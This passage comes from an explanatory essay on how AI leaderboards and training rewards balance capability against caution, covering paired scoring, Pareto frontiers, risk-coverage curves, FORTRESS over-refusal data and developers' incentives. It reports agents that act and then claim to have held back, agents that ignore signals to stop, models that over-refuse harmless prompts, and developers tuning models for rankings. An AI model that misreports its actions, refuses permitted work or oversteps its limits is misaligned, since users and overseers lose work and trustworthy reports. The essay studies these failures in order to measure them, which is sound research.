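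Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The last column is close to the product of the other two, because success on one task in a pair is only weakly related to success on the other. Paired scoring therefore ranks models much like the geometric mean of the two rates does.

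The 17 models averaged 80.6% on tasks that called for action and 59.1% on those that called for restraint. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen that information and carried on.

A prompt can supply some of this caution. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction about restraint, Gemini 3 Flash's paired score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Whether such an instruction helped depended on how cautious the model already was.

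The paired score weights acting and holding back equally, which may not suit every user. Judging by the table, Gemini 3 Flash would handle more tasks correctly than Opus 4.7 if fewer than about 30% of them called for restraint. If only 5% did, Opus 4.7 would be the better choice only if a wrongful action were at least about eight times as harmful as a needless refusal. It could easily be more harmful than that for an agent that can send payments or delete records.

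### Credit for silent inaction

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took none of the prohibited actions but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this silent inaction as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. They also recalculated the scores giving it half and full credit.

| Model | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
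| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (1st) | 67.0% (1st) | 74.7% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% (2nd) | 61.6% (2nd) | 64.1% (5th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% (4th) | 59.0% (3rd) | 65.5% (2nd) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4% (6th) | 57.3% (5th) | 65.2% (3rd) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% (16th) | 45.5% (16th) | 57.6% (13th) |

Half credit hardly changes the order, which has a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original. Full credit lowers the correlation to 0.809. Opus 4.7 falls to fifth because it was silent in only 6.9% of these runs and so gains the least, while Kimi K2.5 was silent in 37.6% and gains 24 points. Many gaps between models are small compared with the margin of error, about 5.5 points either way, so a move of one or two places means little.

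Half credit seems reasonable, because silently failing to send a payment usually does less harm than sending it wrongly. Full credit would be too generous, because an agent that got stuck would look the same as one that recognised the problem but didn't mention it, and either could leave a user believing the work was done.

The opposite mismatch, in which the agent acts and then claims to have held back, is more dangerous and occurred in 2.6% of runs. Liu and colleagues caught most of these cases by checking the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message. Grading only the message would have given the agent credit for restraint it didn't show.

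### Multiplying helpfulness by safety in training

OpenAI has used a multiplied score to train models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which the company published in August 2025, describes a method it used for GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the request. The newer method judges the response instead, and the reward in reinforcement learning is

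reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score falls further for more serious violations. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so a model can earn credit without doing everything the user asked. A zero gate on task completion gives no such credit.

The invented scores below show how this works for a question that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

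| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| General advice without the risky detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

General advice scores highest under both rules, and its lead over full detail is wider when the scores are multiplied. But multiplication also ranks the unsafe answer above the bare refusal, because the unsafe answer's safety score is low but not zero. Multiplication works as a gate only if a serious violation gets a safety score of zero or very close to it.

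OpenAI reported that the method made models safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and substantially more helpful. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. The company found this both in comparisons of production models and in controlled experiments, which are stronger evidence because successive production models differ in many ways besides their safety training. But in those experiments OpenAI compared the method with refusal-based training, not with a reward that added helpfulness and safety together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplying the two scores.

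## Reporting caution and capability on separate axes

A composite score fixes how much capability makes up for a lack of caution, and vice versa, whether its designer adds the two or multiplies them. A publisher can instead report them separately and let readers decide how to weigh them. Some comparisons then need no weights, because one model is better on both.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

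One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measurement and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| K | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| L | 20 | 90 | Yes |
| M | 45 | 40 | No, because K dominates it |

Nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to choose M. Choosing between J, K and L always means giving something up.

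A weighted average never ranks M first, but it never ranks K first either. If capability has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, J scores 20 + 70w, L scores 90 − 70w and K always scores 50. K beats J only if w is below 43% and beats L only if w is above 57%, so no weight lets it beat both. A geometric mean with equal weights ranks K first, with 50 against 42.4 for both J and L.

Whether K deserves to come first depends partly on whether people can combine J and L. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which compares agents on accuracy and cost, points out that a user can choose between two agents at random and get any average result on the line between them. Splitting the work evenly between J and L would average 55 on both measurements, which is better than K.

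This makes sense for costs, because a buyer pays the total bill, but it is less convincing for safety. If a service sent each request to J or L at random, someone who tried the same harmful request five times would have a 97% chance of reaching J at least once. K might be the better choice for that service, although no weighted average would rank it first.

Useless models can also be on the frontier. A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score, so only another model with the same score could dominate it. Likewise, a model that declines all factual questions makes no errors on them.

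### Risk-coverage curves

A single model can offer many combinations of caution and usefulness if it states its confidence in each answer. Someone using the model can then show only the answers above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage, the share of questions answered, but usually also raises selective risk:

selective risk = wrong answers shown ÷ all answers shown

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv. A model whose curve is lower than another's at every level of coverage makes fewer errors however many questions the user wants answered. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much coverage the user needs.

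Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC can improve when a system gets worse. The invented example below shows how this can happen with two systems that each answer ten questions.

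| | System N | System P |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rank of each wrong answer (1 = most confident) | 1, 10 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 50% | 43% |
| Average selective risk (AURC) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Average generalised risk (AUGRC) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

N is more accurate than P and slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but P has the better AURC because N's most confident answer is wrong. That error makes up 100% of the answers shown at the strictest cut-off, 50% at the next and 33% at the one after. With ten questions, an error in the most confident answer adds 29 times as much to the AURC as one in the least confident.

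Traub and colleagues' alternative, the AUGRC, divides the wrong answers shown by all the questions instead of by the answers shown. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place. On a long test,

AUGRC = (1 − q) × A × (1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2

where A is accuracy if the system answers everything and q is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Raising either A or q improves the score.

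Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of estimating confidence on six sets of images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. In one comparison, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, mainly because the other method made a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Tests for language models have faulty labels too. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

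Some users may still want a measure that punishes confident errors heavily, because they are most likely to act on confident answers. Both areas also give equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that nobody would choose. A publisher that reports only the area is again reporting a composite score, with weights that are harder to see. Publishing the whole curve avoids this, and Humanity's Last Exam already collects the confidence scores needed to draw it.

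### FORTRESS

For safety refusals, the two axes can be how much harmful help a model gives and how many harmless requests it refuses. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, measures both. Its released set pairs each of 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a modern version of a 1950 Boston robbery, with robbers who disable the security systems and get away with it. The harmless prompt is a request for an account of the original robbery.

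Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, such as whether the response names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three AI judges answer each question by majority vote, and a model's risk score is the average percentage answered yes. The judges agreed with human graders about 89% of the time. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts the model refuses.

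Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, lists both scores for 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Eight are on the frontier, and the last column below shows the weights that would put each of them first in a weighted average.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Points of risk that one point of over-refusal must be worth for the model to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | Less than 0.22 |
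| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 0.22 to 0.94 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 0.94 to 2 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 | None |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 | 2 to 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 | 24 to 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | More than 50 |

Like model K, o1 can't come first under any weights, although no other model dominates it. Claude Sonnet 4 is on the frontier only because its over-refusal score is 0.01 points lower than o1's, a gap smaller than the effect of one extra refusal. When a frontier is drawn without margins of error, noise alone can therefore put a model on it.

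The two scores also show what changed between versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.45% against 21.07%), but its risk score was nearly three times as high, at 38.01, so whether it was better overall depends on how the two scores are weighted. Claude 4 Opus (thinking) then improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both scores, which would raise its overall rating under any weighting.

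Scale AI measures both risk and over-refusal, but it ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal beside the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is still 13th of 96 entries, slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (13.43) and Claude Fable 5.2 (15.60), even though it refused a fifth of the harmless prompts.

The way the scoring treats providers' safety filters is a more serious problem. If a filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a risk score of zero on that prompt, but a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A provider that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both axes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) avoids this by adding the provider's blocks to the model's own refusals.

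Even separate axes can mix caution with capability. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports the share of permitted cybersecurity requests that a model completes successfully and the same figure for risky requests. A weak model would look safe on the second measure simply because its attempts fail. *CyberDualEval* therefore also reports refusal quality:

share of permitted requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

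This measure is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that accepts everything. Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored close to zero on an equivalent measure, even though it refused more protein-design prompts than any other model they tested.

### Cost gets a frontier more often than caution

Some leaderboards already draw a Pareto frontier, but for accuracy and cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents built on nine models across nine benchmarks and plotted each agent's accuracy against its cost in dollars. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on each benchmark's frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

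These charts have no axis for caution. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They used a language model to search the agents' logs for such behaviour and found agents booking flights with the wrong card. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers on AssistantBench, which tells agents not to guess. A chart of accuracy and cost does not distinguish that restraint from a lack of ability.

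Several of the same researchers later put more emphasis on how agents fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into a reliability score but left safety out, because an average could hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score is

1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

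Even this formula can hide rare but severe violations. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also publish frequency and severity separately, so readers can tell the two agents apart.

Artificial Analysis draws a Pareto line on its chart of AA-Omniscience Net Score against cost per task, but it shows accuracy and hallucination rate in two separate charts. It also plots the Net Score, which already combines knowledge with caution, against the Intelligence Index, but without a Pareto line. Cost may get more attention because everyone can measure it in dollars, while publishers disagree about what counts as caution. But cost isn't a fixed property of a model either, since the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

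Plotting accuracy against the hallucination rate would also create a problem, because that rate rises when a model gives a right answer instead of abstaining. If a model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions turned ten of the abstentions into right answers, its accuracy and hallucination rate would both rise, so neither version would dominate the other. If the axes were right answers and wrong answers as shares of all questions, the new version would dominate, because it would have more right answers and the same number of wrong ones.

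### Ravikumar's four proposals

Ravikumar sets out four changes that would make abstention visible on leaderboards.

| Proposal | What a publisher would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way scoring | Grade each response as right, wrong or abstained, and publish rankings for a range of error penalties | The test has to recognise abstentions reliably |
| Abstention rates | Report how often a model abstains on each type of question | The rate doesn't show whether it abstained on the right questions |
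| Results by capability level | Identify questions on which abstaining is correct, and report results for them separately | A question that is beyond one model may be easy for another |
| Calibration measures | Report calibration error or the Brier score beside accuracy | If a model can abstain, the scores cover only the questions it chose to answer |

The abstention rate matters because accuracy on attempted questions can hide large differences. Two models might both be right on 85% of the questions they attempt. If one abstains on 5% of all questions and the other on 40%, the first gives about 81 right answers and 14 wrong ones per hundred questions, and the second gives 51 right and 9 wrong.

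The third proposal is easiest to apply to questions whose answers no model could know, such as what time it is in a town when the model has no clock or web access. Ravikumar treats questions that only some models can answer as an open problem, and suggests grouping results by subject or difficulty for now.

Ravikumar demonstrates three-way scoring on published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth when the penalty for an error was either 1 or 2. The same data also determine which model leads at any other penalty, expressed here as a confidence threshold.

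| Confidence threshold | Leading model | Does it beat answering nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 47% | o1-preview | Yes |
| 47% to 53% | o1-preview | No |
| 53% to 58% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| Above 58% | Claude 3 Sonnet | No |

These three are also the only ones of the eight that no other model dominates on right and wrong answers. Readers who know roughly how much an error matters to them can find the right row without everyone agreeing on one penalty. But the table doesn't show how the models would adapt to a penalty, because their answers were already fixed.

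Ravikumar also wants publishers to compare abstention rates across languages and groups of users. A model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it doesn't know the answers is behaving correctly, but if it abstains more often in Swahili on questions it could answer as well in Swahili as in English, it is giving Swahili speakers worse service. Reporting accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty would help tell these cases apart.

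The proposals apply only to tests with short, definite answers. In a long report or conversation, a model's confidence can vary from one sentence to the next, and there is no agreed way to decide what counts as an abstention. Of the four, publishing rankings for a range of penalties looks easiest to adopt, since any test that records right, wrong and missing answers already provides the data.

### Too many models on the frontier

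The more measurements a publisher reports, the less a frontier narrows the choice. Suppose 50 models have independent scores on two measurements. Sort them by the first measurement, from best to worst. The model in position k is on the frontier only if it has the highest second score of the first k models, which has a chance of 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 4.5

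Similar calculations give the figures for more measurements.

| Measurements | Expected number on the frontier, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 27.7 |

With five independent measurements, more than half of the models would be on the frontier. Real scores aren't independent, though. The frontier is smaller if the same models tend to do well on everything, and larger if strengths on one measurement come with weaknesses on another. FORTRESS has eight of 26 models on its frontier, compared with about four if its scores were independent. This larger frontier fits Knight and colleagues' finding that models with lower risk scores usually refuse more harmless prompts.

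A publisher can keep the frontier small by plotting only two or three measurements that people have to trade off. Rabanser and colleagues' 12 reliability metrics would be too many. Combining related metrics first would help, but someone would have to choose weights within each group.

A more practical objection is that buyers and journalists want to know which model is best, and a frontier of eight models still leaves a buyer with eight candidates. Ravikumar accepts that people will rank models whatever a publisher does, and suggests ranking them by expected score at a stated threshold. If the publisher provides no ranking, readers may sort by whichever column comes first.

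### Compromises between one ranking and none

Tables like the two above, which show the leader for each range of weights or penalties, are one compromise. They are short, and they show when a small change in the weight or penalty would change the leader. On FORTRESS, Claude 4 Opus (thinking) comes first whether a point of over-refusal is worth 2 points of risk or 20, so readers who disagree about that value could still agree on which model ranks first.

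A publisher could also set a minimum standard, removing every FORTRESS model that refuses more than a certain share of harmless prompts and ranking the rest by risk. o3 would come first with a limit of 10%, and Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) would come first with a limit of 6%. Unlike weights, limits can put any model on the frontier first, including o1, which would lead with a limit of 5.1%. Claude 4 Opus (thinking) would lead with a limit of 5%, so moving the limit by a tenth of a percentage point can change which model comes first.

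The right standard also depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. In their view, an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten can still help someone who checks its work but shouldn't run unattended. A leaderboard with one limit for every use would not reflect this difference.

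Publishers can also let readers set their own weights, as Dynascore did. This suits buyers who know how much errors and refusals matter to them, but many readers will probably keep the default weights. The score they see is then like any other composite score and needs the same care.

### What voting theory says about combining tests

Some designers try to avoid choosing an exchange rate by using only the order of the models on each test. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

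- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of votes.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.

Zhang and Hardt also examined seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed between tests within a benchmark, the more its overall ranking shifted in response to irrelevant changes. A composite that combines capability with caution could be especially unstable because the two often rank models differently.

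Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such problems in published results for MMLU. They compared three models on accuracy, speed and brevity on the formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote across the three measures therefore goes in a circle and has no winner. They searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

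Averaging each model's ranks prevents circular rankings but makes the result depend on which other models are included. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 until Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank and put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

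Majority voting avoids these failures and gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For instance, on a line from small, fast models to large, accurate ones, speed might be highest at one end and accuracy at the other. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined. A designer can check for it before choosing a voting rule.

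Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out weighted averages, because they use the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. With fixed scales, an average always gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model never reverses the order of two others. But someone has to choose how much capability makes up for a given loss of caution. Dominance avoids both that choice and the risk of reversals by leaving some pairs of models unranked. Whether K dominates M depends only on the scores of those two models.

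In their separate study of rigging, Gordienko and colleagues found that the mean win rate was the hardest rule to game on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. To bring a typical model to the top on MMLU, a developer would have to train on a median of 16 of the 57 subjects under the arithmetic mean, 29 under majority voting and 44.5 under the mean win rate. The calculation assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score, so rigging a real leaderboard would probably take more subjects.

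In 2025, HELM switched its capabilities leaderboard from the mean win rate to the mean score, because win rates depended on which models were included and could change with tiny differences in scores. Reporting caution separately gives some protection with either method. A developer who trains on the capability tests can raise a model's average, but this doesn't change a poor safety score that is reported separately.

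## Do these scores change what AI developers build?

Economic theory gives good reason to expect that scores that reward answering over abstaining will lead developers to build models that guess, and there is evidence that developers tune models for some public rankings. It is much harder to show that changing how a score weighs caution has made models more or less cautious. The best test so far came in January 2026, when the Intelligence Index began to count hallucinations, but the results are inconclusive.

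### Effort moves to the rewarded task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who divide their effort between tasks that an employer can measure well and tasks it can't. Higher rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. A teacher paid by pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed wage can work better than a bonus.

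A composite score can have a similar effect when it measures caution but gives it little weight. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort between capability and caution to maximise

0.95 × √(capability effort) + 0.05 × √(caution effort)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort only doubles the result. At the best split, moving a little effort either way gains nothing. This happens when the ratio of capability effort to caution effort is 0.95² to 0.05², or 361 to 1, so caution gets about 0.3% of the effort. If logarithms replace the square roots, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05 and caution gets 5%.

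The table gives caution's share of effort for several kinds of returns.

| Result grows with | Caution has 5% of the weight | Caution has 20% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of effort | 5% | 20% |
| Effort to the power 0.25 | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| Square root of effort | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Effort to the power 0.75 | Less than 0.001% | 0.4% |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more a developer gains by concentrating on whatever has the most weight. But the example assumes that effort spent on caution is no more productive than effort spent on capability. If it were 20 times as productive, caution would get about 5% of the effort even with square-root returns. A difference that large is plausible for abstention, since adding one line to Moon's prompts sharply increased abstention, although teaching a model to abstain on the right questions is harder.

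### Models of benchmark competition

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's theory to benchmarks. A designer announces the weights, and a developer then chooses how much effort to spend, taking into account its cost and the risk that it won't pay off. For a single test item, the best weight is

w × x/(x + r × s)

Here w is the social value of improvement, x is how easily effort improves the result, s is how much results vary by chance, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. If r × s equals x, the item should get half the weight it would get based on social value alone.

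In this model, a developer's effort is proportional to the weight. If improving capability and improving caution were separate and equally difficult tasks, a 5% weight on caution would lead a developer to spend 5% of their effort on it, as in the logarithmic case above. So even the theoretical predictions differ on how much a small weight matters.

Haupt and colleagues also estimated how cheaply developers could improve results on a collection of standard tests. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for 50% of the items, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. The median cost was $8,500 for the fine-tuning items and $250,000 for the pretraining items, so a composite score with equal weights would encourage developers to improve whatever fine-tuning can fix. But the estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, and the measure of social value covers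 only workers' preferences about AI, not harm to users.

Many developers care more about their rank than their score. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model developers who each have a model of fixed underlying quality and can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own effort. If ties go to the better model, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does any benchmark-specific training, and it fails whenever

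cost of overtaking the next model < value of the higher rank

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 6. If the runner-up can overtake the leader at a cost of 3, it gains 1. The former leader then has a reason to respond, and the contest never settles. This cycle is most likely when models have similar scores.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator give every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. They tried this with five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 shared steps, they estimate it would take at least 384,668. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the training they ran, but the difference is so large that the general result could hold even if the estimate is far off.

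This remedy works better for measuring capability than for measuring caution. Training every model on the same examples of when to abstain might show which one learns to abstain best, but customers use the model as its developer released it.

Abstention does even worse if developers are rewarded for how often users choose their model. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that rewarding this win rate can push developers toward similar models. Multiplying the chance of being chosen by the value of the answer gives them more reason to specialise. But in both versions, a model that doesn't answer is never chosen, and every answer is worth at least zero. The theory therefore leaves out the main reason for abstaining, which is that a wrong answer can be worse than none.

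Developers with different strengths may also respond differently to the same score. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, where each developer is four times as productive as the other at a different capability. In equilibrium, each can invest only in its own speciality. By the same logic, one developer could raise its index score by teaching its models more facts, and another by teaching them to abstain.

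### Developers do tune for rankings

The clearest evidence that developers target a ranking comes from the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million votes involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that an undisclosed policy had let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if ten versions were equally good, the highest measured score would, by chance, be on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. In slides on the same research, Singh, Nan and colleagues report that adding Arena data to a model's training significantly raised its win rate.

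When Meta announced Llama 4, it gave an Arena score for an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had contractors working to raise Grok's position on the Arena's web development ranking.

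*The Leaderboard Illusion* studies access and rankings, not refusal rates, so it doesn't show that developers made their models less cautious to win votes. Arena voters usually vote against refusals, though, so tuning for their votes could easily make models less cautious.

Raman and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer released a new top model, the developer's ratings rose most in the categories where it had been furthest behind. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Noise can produce this pattern, because a rating that is low by chance tends to be followed by a higher one, but correcting for noise hardly changed the estimate.

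The rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Developers still kept some distinctive strengths. Cohere, for example, consistently did relatively well in creative writing. Raman and colleagues say their data don't establish that evaluation caused any of this. Developers might instead work on weak categories because customers complain about them. None of the eight categories, which include coding, mathematics and creative writing, measures caution directly.

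### What launch announcements emphasise

Launch announcements show which results companies want customers to notice. The table covers four announcements from the months before the Intelligence Index began counting hallucinations.

| Announcement | Results near the top | Evidence about hallucination or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Mathematics and coding tests | Fewer factual errors than earlier models, and confident answers about missing images 9% of the time, against 86.7% for o3 |
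| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | User preferences and first place on the Arena's text ranking | Hallucination rate down from about 12% to 4% on information-seeking prompts |
| Google, Gemini 3 (November 2025) | First place on the Arena, then Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond | 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | No headline figure, though it reported other safety results |

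All four led with capability or popularity. OpenAI and xAI also promoted lower error rates before the index gave any weight to hallucinations, so they evidently thought some customers cared about them.

Companies can choose a measure that makes their models look good, though. Google presented Gemini 3 Pro's SimpleQA Verified score as progress on factual accuracy. The same model had an 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so readers of the announcement would have learned how well it recalled facts but not how often it guessed.

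### Before and after January 2026

If developers build for the Intelligence Index, hallucination rates should have fallen after it began to count them.

The next table combines results for version 1 of the test, from Jackson and colleagues and The Decoder, with later results from Artificial Analysis. The settings in brackets mostly control how much a model reasons before answering. A dash means Artificial Analysis highlighted only the hallucination rate in its summary.

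| Model (setting) | Released | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 1 | 41% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 1 | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | December 2025 | 1 | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 1 | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | – | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1 | 56% | 91% |
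| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1 | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | – | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | November 2025 | 1 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | February 2026 | 1 | 46% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | 1 | about 46% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | September 2026 | 1.1 | – | 50% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 | 41% | 64% |
| Grok 4.20 v2 (reasoning) | Spring 2026 | 1 | – | 17% |

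Opus 4.7's accuracy is calculated from its hallucination rate and its Net Score of 26. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88% at launch and 91% in the March 2026 results used here, so the drop to Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 or 41 points, depending on the starting figure. The figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra date from October and November 2026 and very likely come from version 1.1, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier rates.

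Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the theory best. Its accuracy was less than a point below Gemini 3 Pro's, but wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Under the January weights, these changes added about 2.5 index points. Grok and Claude Opus also became much more cautious by April.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy on the test so far but also an 86% hallucination rate. Despite that rate, it led the whole index by three points, breaking a tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). Matching Opus 4.7's 36% rate without losing accuracy would have added about three more points.

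Chinese developers also diverged. The next table uses the March 2026 results to compare each company's last comparable model before the change with its first one after it.

| Developer | Models | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z AI | GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 29% to 27% | 90% to 34% |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash to its February 2026 version | 25% to 20% | 91% to 48% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K2.5 | 30% to 34% | 72% to 65% |
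| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max Thinking (preview) to Qwen3.5 397B | 28% to 31% | 91% to 89% |
| MiniMax | M2.1 to M2.5 | 20% to 26% | 67% to 89% |

A developer may lose few correct answers by making a model more cautious. GLM-5 gave 39 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GLM-4.7, and only about 2 fewer right ones. If the difference came entirely from abstaining more, only about 6% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Few users would miss those answers, and the change added more than 3 points to the model's index score.

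Rates fell for seven of the nine developers. This count compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and Grok 4 with Grok 4.20, because using those companies' lowest-numbered April entries would mix short and long gaps between models. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of the nine rates would fall by chance about 9% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of a general move toward caution, and it does not show what caused the falls.

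### Why the index may not be the cause

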